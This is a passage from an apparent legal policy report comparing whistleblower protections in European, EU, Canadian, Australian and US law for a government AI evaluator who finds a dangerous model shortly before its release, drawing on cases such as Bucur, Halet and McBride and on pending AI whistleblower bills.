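Constantin Bucur's case is closer to the classified version of the running example. In 1996 he monitored phone taps for Romania's intelligence service. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Bucur et Toma c. Roumanie* (2013), he became suspicious because colleagues filled in the register of taps in pencil, entries lacked details such as the number of the prosecutor's authorisation, and the targets included many journalists, politicians and business people.

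Bucur told his head of department, who reprimanded him and advised him to drop the matter. He then approached a member of the parliamentary committee that oversaw the service. The member told him that the committee would do nothing, because its chairman had ties to the service's director, and recommended a press conference. Bucur held one that May and released recordings of tapped calls. A military court gave him a suspended sentence of two years. (Mircea Toma, a journalist whose calls the service had tapped, joined the complaint to Strasbourg with his daughter.)

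Romania argued that prosecutors had authorised the taps. The Strasbourg judges objected that the Romanian courts had checked only that the authorisations existed, and had refused to consider whether the "ultrasecret" label was justified or whether the public's interest in knowing outweighed the interest in secrecy. Romania also withheld the full case file from the judges and never claimed that the disclosure had damaged the service. Bucur won on free speech and the right to a fair trial.

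A European judge therefore has to examine whether a secrecy marking is justified, which gives the evaluator an argument that Thomas Drake did not have in the United States.

### Six criteria, and what *Halet* changed

The court weighs six things when a government punishes someone for disclosing confidential information from work:

- whether the employee had another effective way to report the problem;
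- how strong the public interest in the information is;
- whether the information is authentic, or the employee took care to check it;
- how much harm the disclosure did;
- whether the employee acted in good faith or out of a grievance or for gain;
- how severe the penalty was.

The court refined these criteria in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), fifteen years after Guja's case. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist sixteen documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies. A colleague had already leaked far more. Luxembourg's courts fined Halet €1,000, but the Strasbourg court ruled for him by 12 votes to 5.

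Three of the refinements matter to an evaluator. An employee can skip internal reporting if, for example, the internal route is unreliable or likely to bring retaliation. The information can concern lawful conduct, including a private company's. The public interest is usually strongest when someone has broken the law, weaker when the conduct is lawful but "reprehensible", and weakest when the information only contributes to a public controversy. Judges must count all the harm a disclosure causes, including to third parties and the public, not only the harm to the employer.

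Four of the dissenting judges thought the last category of public interest was so vague that it could cover almost anything, including a leader's medical records. That worry is fair for gossip, but less so for a measured danger to a water supply. Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023), by contrast, argues that the court still gives whistleblowers too little protection. A six-part balancing test does make it hard to know in advance whether a disclosure will be protected.

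### Scoring the water-utility finding

Suppose the evaluator works for a European government. Their superiors ignore the written report and a reminder. On the eighth day, the evaluator tells a newspaper which model is dangerous, what it can do and that its safeguards fail, but gives no prompts or attack code.

| Criterion | Unclassified version | Classified version |
|---|---|---|
| Other channels | Fairly good, though a judge may ask why the evaluator did not also try a regulator | Doubtful, unless bodies cleared to receive secrets could not have helped in time |
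| Public interest | Strong | Strong |
| Authenticity | Strong, if the evaluator repeated the test and admits its limits | The same, even if the government withholds the report from the court |
| Harm | Moderate: losses for the developer, and less trust in confidential testing | Potentially serious: foreign spies learn which model to steal, or what the state can detect |
| Motive | Good, if the evaluator has no grievance and no stake in a rival company | The same |
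| Penalty | Dismissal would count heavily for the evaluator | Prison would count even more heavily |

The evaluator would probably win the unclassified case. The government's best argument on public interest is that nobody broke a rule, since the release was lawful and officials had no duty to stop it. But the court has treated information about poor care for elderly people as vitally important without requiring proof of a crime, and officials who withhold a warning about drinking water seem at least as open to criticism.

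The court could rule either way if the findings were classified. Romania did not allege any harm in Bucur, but a government defending its AI tests certainly would, and it might be right. The court also accepts that states can legitimately make it a crime to disclose some secrets. Bucur had approached a member of the oversight committee before going public, so an evaluator who skipped the equivalent body would have a much weaker case.

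These rulings take far longer than ten days. Guja waited almost five years after his dismissal and Bucur more than sixteen years after his press conference, because applicants must normally exhaust their options in national courts first. A judgment also does not guarantee reform. According to the European Implementation Network's *Government surveillance in Romania*, changes to prevent unjustified secret surveillance there are still incomplete.

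### How the Convention reaches Brussels

The AI Office can do more about a dangerous finding than CAISI can. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, the Office can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or restrict a model's sale, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", so an evaluator's superiors may already be in talks with the developer even if they seem idle.

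An official whom the Commission dismisses for a disclosure cannot sue the EU in Strasbourg, but can sue in the EU's own courts in Luxembourg and rely on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU institutions. Article 11 of the Charter protects freedom of expression, and Article 52(3) gives Charter rights the same meaning and scope as the matching Convention rights, so the official can cite *Guja* in Luxembourg.

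The leading case on officials' speech predates *Guja* and is less favourable to officials. It concerns Bernard Connolly, who headed a Commission unit on monetary affairs. In 1995, while on leave, he published *The Rotten Heart of Europe*, an attack on monetary union, without asking for the permission that the rules then required. The Commission dismissed him in January 1996.

In *Case C-274/99 P* (2001), the European Court of Justice upheld Connolly's dismissal. It recognised that officials have freedom of expression and used the Convention to decide how far the EU could limit it. The court accepted the rule requiring permission to publish because the Commission could refuse only where publication was liable to cause serious harm to the Communities' interests. Connolly's tone also counted against him. The Irish Times' *Europe upholds author's dismissal* reported that the court found the book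 "insulting" as well as critical. He later brought a complaint against the member states to the European Court of Human Rights, which declined to hear it.

Michaël Cwik, another Commission official, did ask for permission to publish, and the Commission refused. He challenged the refusal and won, because an institution cannot block a text merely for disagreeing with it, as Agence Europe's *Ruling in favour of freedom of expression of European officials* (2000) explains. The Commission appealed and lost.

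A short factual warning would have little in common with Connolly's book. But both men wanted to publish opinions, and neither revealed a company's confidential test results. It is unclear how far the EU courts would follow *Guja* if an official disclosed such results.

### What the Staff Regulations allow

The Staff Regulations are the EU's employment law for its officials, and most of the relevant articles also apply to its temporary and contract staff. National experts on loan to the Office stay employed by their home governments and work under separate rules.

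Article 17 forbids officials to disclose, without authorisation, any information they receive in the line of duty unless it is already public. The duty applies even if the information is unclassified and disclosure would do no harm, and it continues after the official leaves. Article 17 covers the water-utility finding in both versions.

Article 17a covers publications about the EU's work. Since 2004 officials have had to give notice rather than ask permission. The institution then has 30 working days to object, and to do so it must show that the text could seriously prejudice the EU's legitimate interests. If it does not object in that time, the official may publish. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised the planned reform in 2002, saying it would keep a system of prior censorship. An evaluator could have to wait about six weeks, and would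 still be bound by the duty of secrecy in Article 17 even if the institution did not object.

Articles 22a to 22c deal with whistleblowing. Under Article 22a, an official who learns of possible illegal activity that harms the EU's interests, or of a serious failure by staff to meet their obligations, must report it in writing. The report can go to a superior, the head of the department, the institution's secretary-general or the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF). *Whistleblower protection*, published by the EU staff union Renouveau et Démocratie, calls this an obligation without sufficient protection.

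That list does not include dangers. The European Ombudsman's rules for its own staff give fraud, corruption, theft and serious violations of professional obligations as examples of reportable misconduct. The evaluator should therefore report either that the developer appears to be breaking the AI Act or that superiors have seriously neglected their duties, and cite the test result as evidence.

Article 22b also allows an official to disclose information to five other recipients: the European Ombudsman and the presidents of the Commission, the Council, the Parliament and the Court of Auditors. It does not cover disclosure to newspapers, national regulators, ordinary members of the Parliament or the developer. The official must honestly and reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must already have told OLAF or their own institution, and must have given that body the time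 it set for acting. The body has up to 60 days to set that period.

The waiting period does not apply if the official can show that it is unreasonable in the circumstances, and a release in ten days would be very strong grounds. The evaluator could report to the head of the department and OLAF on the first day, then write to the Parliament's president and the Ombudsman on the fourth. None of these recipients can stop a release, and they may not respond well. The Ombudsman's file *Article 22b of the Staff Regulations* records an allegation that the Council failed to respond adequately to an official's disclosure to its president.

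Article 22c requires each institution to have a procedure for handling complaints from staff about how it treated them after they made a report. The Commission was revising its internal whistleblowing rules in 2026. Renouveau et Démocratie's *The draft revision of the whistleblowing internal rules falls drastically short* (2026) argued that the Commission had not meaningfully adopted for its own staff the standards that EU law sets for everyone else. Renouveau et Démocratie is a union and has an interest in making this argument, but the short list of recipients supports it.

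### Outside experts and Article 78

The AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Article 78 of the AI Act binds these experts, but the Staff Regulations do not, because they are not officials. The article requires confidentiality from the Commission and "any other natural or legal person involved" in applying the act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*. The duty covers trade secrets and source code, and the Commission's *Recital 167* adds security interests and classified information.

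Article 78 makes an exception for trade secrets by referring to Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which excuses people who disclose a secret in exercising freedom of expression, or who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. A contracted evaluator who publishes a plain-language warning could rely on this exception, but it does not cover classified information. Article 78 sets no penalty for an individual expert, so any punishment would come from the expert's contract or from national law.

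Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 for letting companies use trade secrecy to obstruct regulators. Superiors at the Office should not be able to cite the article to justify staying silent, because its later paragraphs preserve the authorities' power to issue warnings. Those paragraphs also let the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements. Both powers belong to the institutions, so an individual expert cannot exercise them.

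The Office's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can also send the Office a formal alert that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Office does not have to act on it, but an alert from the panel is harder to ignore than an email from one evaluator.

### Whom the Whistleblower Directive protects

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through work. It covers private-sector employees, national civil servants, contractors, suppliers and former staff. The breach can be in another organisation that the person deals with at work, so a contracted evaluator can report the developer whose model they test.

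This protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. Some reports about product safety or information security qualified before then.

The directive mostly doesn't cover EU officials. Its preamble leaves them to the Staff Regulations, except when they report breaches that occur in a work-related context outside their employment with the EU. An AI Office official might argue that a developer's breach meets this exception because it happens outside the Office, but the exception seems meant for breaches that officials learn about outside their EU work. The directive could therefore protect a contractor but not an official who ran the same test.

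That protection can include going to the press. A person may do so in any of these situations:

- they reported to an outside authority, and it took no appropriate action within three months (or six in justified cases);
- they reasonably believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest";
- they reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or has little chance of success.

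The second ground fits a release that is ten days away and requires no earlier report, so on this point the directive is more protective than *Guja*. The directive also shields the person from liability for disclosing trade secrets if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

None of this helps if the finding is classified, because the directive does not affect the law on classified information. A contractor who gave a newspaper a "Secret" finding would have to rely on the Convention or the Charter.

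### A danger that breaks no rule

The directive protects reports of "breaches", meaning acts or omissions that are unlawful or defeat the purpose of the EU rules it covers. A dangerous model is not automatically a breach, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including foreseeable threats to public health and safety. If a model can take over a water plant and its safeguards fail, the evaluator has good reason to suspect the developer has not met that duty.

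Timing complicates this because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which might allow a developer to say that it has broken no rule yet. However, the directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", and a fixed release date makes that fairly easy to show. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but that exemption does not fit a commercial product.

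The evaluator would have more trouble if the developer had assessed the risk properly, taken reasonable precautions and accepted the remaining risk. The public might still be in danger, but there would be no obvious breach to report.

The AI Office's own reporting channel adds to the confusion. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people with a professional connection to AI developers. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, quotes an invitation to report both breaches and "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The Office may therefore accept a report that the directive does not protect. Anyone using the tool should describe the danger and say which duty they think the developer has broken.

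National law can protect disclosures that the directive leaves out, because the directive lets member states offer broader protection. France protects people who report a threat to the general interest, and Ireland covers danger to anyone's health or safety. A contractor's rights may therefore depend on which country's law governs the job.

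## Canada's public-interest defence and Australia's prosecution of David McBride

Canada and Australia each have an AI safety institute inside their industry departments, but they treat people who disclose secrets differently. Canada lets some of them argue in court that they acted in the public interest, a defence that neither Thomas Drake in the United States nor David Shayler in the United Kingdom had. Australia imprisoned David McBride, an army lawyer who gave secret documents to journalists, after a judge rejected a similar argument. For an evaluator with a dangerous finding, however, the Canadian defence is less useful than it sounds and less useful than one Australian rule.

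### Who can use the Canadian defence

Section 15 of the Government of Canada's *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act* (1985) provides a public-interest defence to only two offences, both of which concern people "permanently bound to secrecy". Most of these people are current or former staff of listed bodies, such as the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's counterpart to the NSA. The list includes no AI body, but the head of a department can bind a person by written notice if the person's job involves "special operational information" and doing so is in the interest of national security.

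Special operational information mostly concerns the government's covert work, including its sources, targets and methods of collecting intelligence. Disclosing it is punishable by up to 14 years in prison. The water-utility finding describes a company's product, so it probably falls outside the definition, unless the report also reveals how CSE probes models or uses them for its own hacking.

An ordinary evaluator who leaked a secret report would more likely face section 4 of the same act, an older offence with the same maximum sentence. The section 15 defence, which an intelligence officer could raise, does not apply to that offence. In 2006 an Ontario judge struck down important parts of section 4 as unconstitutional, in a case about a journalist whose home police had searched. Those parts are still printed in the act, and the ruling does not bind courts in other provinces. Prosecutors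 could also charge a leaker with breach of trust by a public officer, and section 15 does not apply to that offence either.

Canada's public-interest defence also does not help an evaluator who warns a colleague at CAISI or UK AISI without permission. Anyone with a Canadian security clearance who gives protected information to a foreign government can be imprisoned for up to two years, or for life if the disclosure harms Canadian interests.

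### A danger without an offence

A defendant who can use section 15 must first show that they acted to reveal a federal offence they reasonably believed someone working for the Canadian government had committed, was committing or was about to commit. If they show this, the judge weighs the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy. The judge considers how serious the offence was, how much harm the disclosure risked, whether it went further than necessary, and whether the defendant tried reasonable alternatives first.

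The defendant must also have taken the concern to the head of their department or, if that was impractical, to the Deputy Attorney General. If they heard nothing within a reasonable time, they must then have gone to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, the watchdog for this work, and again waited a reasonable time for a reply. Read literally, the section denies the defence to anyone who gets a timely reply from the agency, even a useless one.

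A defendant can skip these steps if the disclosure was "necessary to avoid grievous bodily harm or death", which seems to fit the water-utility finding. This exception removes only the duty to report internally first, so the defendant must still be revealing an official's offence, and in the running example there may not be one. A crime by the developer would not count, because its staff do not work for the government. Superiors who ignore a warning may be negligent in the everyday sense, but criminal negligence requires a legal duty to act and a reckless disregard for people's lives or safety.

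The result would change if an official had taken a bribe to suppress the test, or had destroyed the report to keep it from someone who had requested it under Canada's access-to-information law. The evaluator could then reveal the crime, and as much about the model as people needed to understand that crime.

A reasonable argument for this requirement is that a judge can decide whether an official broke a law more easily than whether an AI model is dangerous enough to justify a leak. But the requirement excludes grave dangers that involve no crime, which the British Law Commission's proposed defence could have covered.

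No court appears to have decided a case on the basis of section 15. In 2023, Cameron Ortis, a police intelligence official, became the first person to stand trial for these offences. He argued that he had authority for his actions, but a jury convicted him and he received a 14-year sentence.

### Canada's emergency rule for civil servants

A different law, the *Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act* (2005), protects Canadian civil servants from retaliation when they report wrongdoing to a supervisor, a designated senior officer or the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, an independent official approved by Parliament. Wrongdoing includes creating "a substantial and specific danger" to people's lives, health or safety, by acting or failing to act. The wrongdoing must be "in or relating to the public sector", so the evaluator should describe the officials' inaction as well as the model.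 The government could reply that the developer created the danger and officials merely failed to remove it.

Section 16 also lets civil servants disclose a matter to the public if they lack "sufficient time" to use the ordinary channels and reasonably believe that the matter is a serious offence or an imminent risk of a substantial and specific danger. A danger is enough here, even without a crime. An official explaining the act to a parliamentary committee said the civil servant must prove this, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca.

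That condition could defeat the evaluator's claim. The test is whether there was time to *make* a disclosure through the ordinary channels, and an evaluator with ten days left can email the Commissioner in an hour. The evaluator in the example has already told a supervisor. A sympathetic tribunal might instead consider whether there was time for the disclosure to have any effect. That reading would better suit a rule about emergencies, but the wording favours the government.

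Section 16 also excludes information covered by any restriction "created by or under any Act of Parliament". The words "or under" make this much stricter than the American rule. Robert MacLean won in the US Supreme Court because an agency's regulation was not a "law", but in Canada a regulation made under an act would remove the protection. A promise of confidentiality to a developer is less likely to count, unless a statute or regulation backs it.

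The act does not cover the armed forces, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or CSE. Those bodies must set up their own procedures that the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, considers similar to the act's. Section 16 never covers special operational information, whoever holds it. Outside researchers get less protection than civil servants. The act bars their employers from punishing them for telling the Commissioner about wrongdoing in government, but not for telling a newspaper.

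Departments must report how many disclosures their staff make to supervisors and senior officers. The act does not appear to require anyone to count disclosures to the public, so there is no official figure for how often civil servants use section 16.

An evaluator who fell outside section 16 could still rely on older case law, which the act preserves. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that civil servants may publicly oppose policies that endanger life, health or safety, despite their duty of loyalty. A Government of Canada chronology describes a later case about two Health Canada scientists who had publicly criticised the department's drug reviews. In 2000 the Federal Court held that the duty of loyalty, with exceptions like the one for dangerous policies, was a reasonable limit on free expression. It also held that civil servants should first raise a concern internally, as the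 evaluator has done.

### What McBride complained about

David McBride served twice in Afghanistan as a legal officer. According to the ACT Supreme Court's *R v McBride (No 4)* (2024), he believed that military police were investigating special forces soldiers for murder without reasonable suspicion, because commanders worried about appearances. That complaint was nearly the opposite of what many people know him for, which is exposing Australian war crimes.

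McBride first went through official channels, complaining in May 2014 to the police and the Inspector General of the Australian Defence Force. In August he delivered a long submission with 86 supporting documents, most of them secret. An officer explained how to have the submission treated as a disclosure under Australia's whistleblower law, but McBride declined. The inquiry reported a year later that some search warrants had been invalid but that it could not substantiate many of his complaints.

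By then he had given the file to two journalists, Chris Masters and Andrew Clark, neither of whom published anything. In 2016 he gave it, with more documents, to Daniel Oakes of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC). Oakes used the material in *The Afghan Files*, a July 2017 series about unlawful killings by Australian soldiers. McBride told police that when Oakes warned him what the story would be, he answered, "Never call me again." An evaluator who hands over a whole file takes the same risk, since the reporter might write about how the government tests models instead of the dangerous finding.

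McBride took 235 documents from defence buildings, 207 of them marked "Secret". He kept them in plastic tubs in a living-room cupboard, even while prospective buyers walked through the house. He later agreed that public disclosure of many of the documents would probably have harmed Australia's defence, security or foreign relations. There was no evidence that anyone but the journalists had seen the files he gave them.

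### Why the court rejected his argument from duty

McBride first claimed immunity under the whistleblower law. He dropped the claim in October 2022, after the government objected on national-security grounds to his expert evidence, so no court decided whether the law protected him.

McBride's other argument relied on section 73A of the Defence Act, which forbids members of the armed forces to communicate military information unless they do so in the course of their official duty. He argued that his oath of service gave him a duty to act in Australia's interest, which could include disobeying an order to keep quiet. In November 2023 Justice David Mossop ruled that he would tell the jury that no such duty could override a lawful order (Riotact, 2023). The appeal court refused to hear a challenge to the ruling before the trial, and McBride pleaded guilty the next day.

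In May 2024 Mossop sentenced McBride to five years and eight months, with no parole for the first 27 months. The theft charge had a maximum of ten years, but section 73A has no maximum. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Dark day for democracy as military whistleblower David McBride imprisoned* (2024) objected that his documents had led to reporting that an official inquiry later confirmed. That is a good argument that the reporting was valuable, though the inquiry had begun before the military learned of his leaks.

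McBride's appeal failed in May 2025. Euronews (2025) reports that the judges held that his oath required him to carry out his duties "according to the law". The High Court of Australia ended the case in October, when seven judges found too little reason to doubt that decision (*McBride v The King*, 2025). McBride left prison in August 2026, on the first day he was eligible for parole.

The courts' argument was strong for soldiers, since an army cannot easily let each member decide which orders serve the public. A civilian evaluator does not take a soldier's oath but would be in a similar legal position. Since 2018, Australian civil servants have risked up to seven years in prison for disclosing information classified "Secret" or higher. The law's defence for public-interest reporting protects people who work in journalism, but not their sources.

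### Australia's emergency disclosures

McBride tried to use a whistleblower law, the Australian Government's *Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013* (2023), which covers federal civil servants, military personnel and government contractors' staff. People whose disclosures meet its conditions are immune from criminal and civil liability and from discipline, whereas the American WPA protects only a whistleblower's job.

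Ananian-Welsh (2020), in *Whistleblowing to the Media*, identifies two ways to reach a journalist under the act. One is an "external disclosure", which normally requires an internal report first, followed by an inadequate or overdue investigation. Agencies generally have 90 days to investigate, so this route is useless to someone who has only ten days.

An "emergency disclosure" under section 26 fits better. The official must reasonably believe that the information concerns a substantial and imminent danger to someone's health or safety, and may reveal only what is necessary to alert people to it. Only exceptional circumstances justify an external disclosure before an internal investigation is finished. The official may tell almost anyone except a foreign public official, so they could tell the developer or a newspaper but not a colleague at UK AISI.

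Section 26 does not separately require misconduct by an official for an emergency disclosure. If courts read it that way, an Australian evaluator would avoid the main weakness of the Canadian defence. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Agency Guide to the Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013* describes both routes as ways to disclose wrongdoing in government, so the evaluator should also mention the officials' inaction.

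Neither route covers "intelligence information", which includes anything that came from an intelligence agency and anything that might reveal its methods. A Senate inquiry recorded concern about this exclusion in 2013 (Parliament of Australia), and Ananian-Welsh still found the act's protections especially weak in the intelligence sector in 2020.

However, classified information is not always intelligence information, so the emergency route might still apply if the Australian institute made the water-utility finding with its own tests and marked it "Secret". The government would surely contest this, and an evaluator who lost the argument could go to prison.

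### Reform in 2025 and 2026

The wording of section 15 did not change between July 2019 and April 2026, according to the Government of Canada's online text, and Parliament did not amend the civil servants' act between August 2024 and June 2026. Bill C-290, which would have strengthened that act, passed the House of Commons but died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

A committee considered an amendment that would have let civil servants go public once the Commissioner or a senior officer had decided not to investigate. A witness objected that officials may refuse to investigate for very good reasons and that the change "opens the door very wide" (testimony on openparliament.ca). The objection is fair for ordinary grievances, but weaker if the civil servant must also show a serious danger. The amendment would not have helped an evaluator whose superiors never answered.

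In Australia, independent members of parliament introduced a bill in February 2025 to create a whistleblower protection authority. Andrew Wilkie, a former intelligence officer who supported the bill, was still complaining of "weak legal protections" when McBride was released, according to Garbutt-Young and Brown's *'Happy to be out'*.

### The same finding in Ottawa and Canberra

Suppose an evaluator at each country's institute gives a newspaper a short warning on the eighth day, without prompts or attack code.

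| Version of the finding | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | Section 16 may protect the job, if the evaluator can show that time was too short and no act or regulation restricts the information | Probably a valid emergency disclosure, if the danger counts as imminent; protects the job and gives immunity from prosecution |
| Marked "Secret" by the institute's own department | No protection under section 16; possible prosecution without a public-interest defence | Arguably still a valid emergency disclosure, but at the risk of prison |
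| Received from an intelligence agency | Section 15 helps only someone bound to secrecy who is revealing an official's crime | No protection for going outside government |

In the first two versions, the Canadian evaluator has the safer choice of reporting to the Integrity Commissioner. Most legal restrictions on disclosure do not block the ordinary channels, so the evaluator can send the Commissioner even a "Secret" report on the first day, securely and with no more detail than necessary. However, the Commissioner cannot order a company to delay a release, and if the Commissioner did nothing, the evaluator would still have little protection for going to the press.

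The Australian evaluator should make an internal disclosure on the first day through the act's process, which McBride declined to use. If nobody has acted by the eighth day, the dated disclosure will help show that the circumstances were exceptional. It will be harder to prove that the danger was imminent.

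## Reforms and how they would have worked in these cases

In all of these countries, an evaluator with ten days until a model's release can usually report to someone in authority, but the recipient rarely has to answer before the release. Several proposals in the US Congress deal with dangerous AI models or the people who warn about them. The sponsors mostly had AI companies and their staff in mind, so the proposals would help government evaluators less than their titles suggest.

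### Whom the pending US bills cover

The main whistleblower proposal is U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May as S.1792. Its House counterpart is H.R.3460. The act would forbid employers to punish an employee or contractor for reporting an "AI violation". That term covers breaches of federal law and any failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Workers could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or any member of Congress.

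The bill defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce who pays the worker. This almost certainly excludes CAISI, the NSA and the army, because the definition does not mention government agencies and courts normally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government. That is an inference from the wording, but *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, supports it by describing the bill as protecting "those developing and deploying AI". The exclusion matters little to a CAISI civil servant, who already has the WPA, but an NSA evaluator or an army officer has weaker protection now and would gain nothing from the bill.

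The bill would do more to protect people who test models for the government but are on a private payroll. For example, it would bar a nonprofit with a CAISI research agreement from firing a tester who told Congress about the water-utility finding, even if neither contractor statute covered the tester. It would probably also cover an engineer on loan to CAISI whose company still pays their salary.

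Even so, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave contracted evaluators exposed. It restrains a tester's own employer, but the developer whose model that employer is examining under contract could retaliate in other ways. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that developers can revoke a tester's access through their terms of service. For someone whose job is testing that developer's models, losing access could be as damaging as dismissal.

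Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who gets access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Read literally, that could include CAISI's civil servants, who test models under written agreements with developers. If it did, a developer could not blacklist an evaluator who hoped to work in the industry later. But Commerce could still dismiss the evaluator, whose only protection against dismissal would be the WPA.

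They also want to delete the words about failing to respond appropriately. As the bill stands, a whistleblower might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and an employer could cite almost any response as a defence. The evaluator in the running example would find it hard to prove the response was inadequate, because nobody has explained what superiors did with the report.

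Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered that bill the proposal's best chance of a vote.

The Great American AI Act is a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the same month, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the draft would turn leading state laws against retaliation into nationwide standards. California's law, an obvious model, protects staff at frontier developers, and only for risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists "employee whistleblower protections" among the draft's rules for frontier models. This part of the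 draft apparently would not protect government evaluators.

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act comes closer to addressing the evaluator's problem. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". The sponsors released a draft text on December 2, 2026. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, and the commerce secretary could block a release.

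Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' account mentions protection for those evaluators. If they were civil servants at Commerce, the WPA would normally cover them. Their case would also be stronger than it is today, because superiors who ignored the water-utility finding would be failing to use a power Congress had given them for this purpose.

The act could also leave evaluators worse off. A law that puts officials inside companies will probably include a secrecy clause. If Congress wrote a direct ban on disclosure into that clause, the ruling in Robert MacLean's case would no longer help an evaluator who warned the press. Congress could prevent this by adding that the clause does not affect whistleblower rights.

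Most of the act's measures would start after 18 months, but the emergency power would start almost immediately. Two rival bills, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. More of the people who find dangers will therefore be private employees not covered by the WPA, which makes the gap in Grassley's bill more important.

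### Dangers that a private company creates

Congress could most easily help CAISI's civil servants by amending the WPA to state that it protects warnings about a substantial and specific danger, no matter who created the danger. British law already works this way. The case for the change rests on an inference from two American disputes, Cathy Covington's and Eileen McCarthy's, in which agencies argued that the act did not cover disclosures of private wrongdoing.

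The amendment would not have helped McCarthy, who reported suspected fraud rather than a danger. Covington's main disclosure qualified without it, but with it she might have spent less time arguing the point. It would have made no difference to MacLean, Rick Bright or Franz Gayl, who all criticised their own agencies. The amendment matters for AI evaluators because they examine other people's products.

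A second sentence would have to address the Trade Secrets Act, which may bar the evaluator from describing the model at all. Congress could provide that a plain-language description of a danger, without technical detail, is not "specifically prohibited by law" for the purposes of the WPA. The evaluator could then name the model and say what it can do, but would still lose protection if they handed over test scores or transcripts that contained the company's secrets.

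### Recorded dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

A better internal procedure might make some outside disclosures unnecessary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, has long had a procedure for staff who disagree with its technical decisions. An employee files a "differing professional opinion", which sets out the agency's position, the employee's own view and what could happen if the agency is wrong. A senior manager appoints a small panel of people who did not work on the decision, including someone from a list the employee suggests. The panel reports, the manager decides in writing, and the employee can appeal to the agency's senior leadership.

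Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in July 2013. He argued that new information about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer complied with its licence and should shut down until its owner proved it safe. The procedure required his superiors to respond, and the NRC rejected his opinion in May 2014 and his appeal that September. It then published the file, so outsiders could read his argument and the agency's answer.

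The NRC's record is mixed, however. An internal study in 2018 reported that some employees who had raised differing views believed they had suffered for it, and that others stayed silent out of fear. Secrecy labels can also hinder disclosure. In 2012 another NRC engineer, Lawrence Criscione, wrote to the agency's chair, with copies to Congress, about the risk that a dam failure would flood a South Carolina nuclear plant. The agency treated the information as security-sensitive, and its inspector general investigated him, but prosecutors declined to bring charges.

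CAISI would need a much faster version, since Peck's case took fourteen months. A panel of two or three scientists from elsewhere in NIST could check the water-utility test in two days, and a named official could answer in writing on the third day. Such a procedure would have given Gayl a permitted way around his supervisors, who reprimanded him for emailing a senior commander directly. The majority in *Garcetti* recommended internal procedures of this kind. The procedure would have done little for Thomas Drake, because the inspector general had already agreed with much of the complaint he supported.

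### An outside recipient with a short deadline

If the agency still does nothing, the evaluator needs someone outside it who can read the report and act in time. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* proposes a designated government office, or at least a hotline, for warnings about AI risks. LawAI suggests using an agency that already handles AI security information, and at the time had a Commerce Department bureau in mind. That would suit an employee of an AI company, but not the evaluator in the example, whose complaint is that Commerce ignored the finding.

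A different proposal, a bill drafted by Anthropic, would give independent evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to Commerce, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarises Politico's account. Only a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, would justify blocking a model. The draft puts the deadline on the evaluator, but the evaluator in the example reported promptly, so it is officials who need one.

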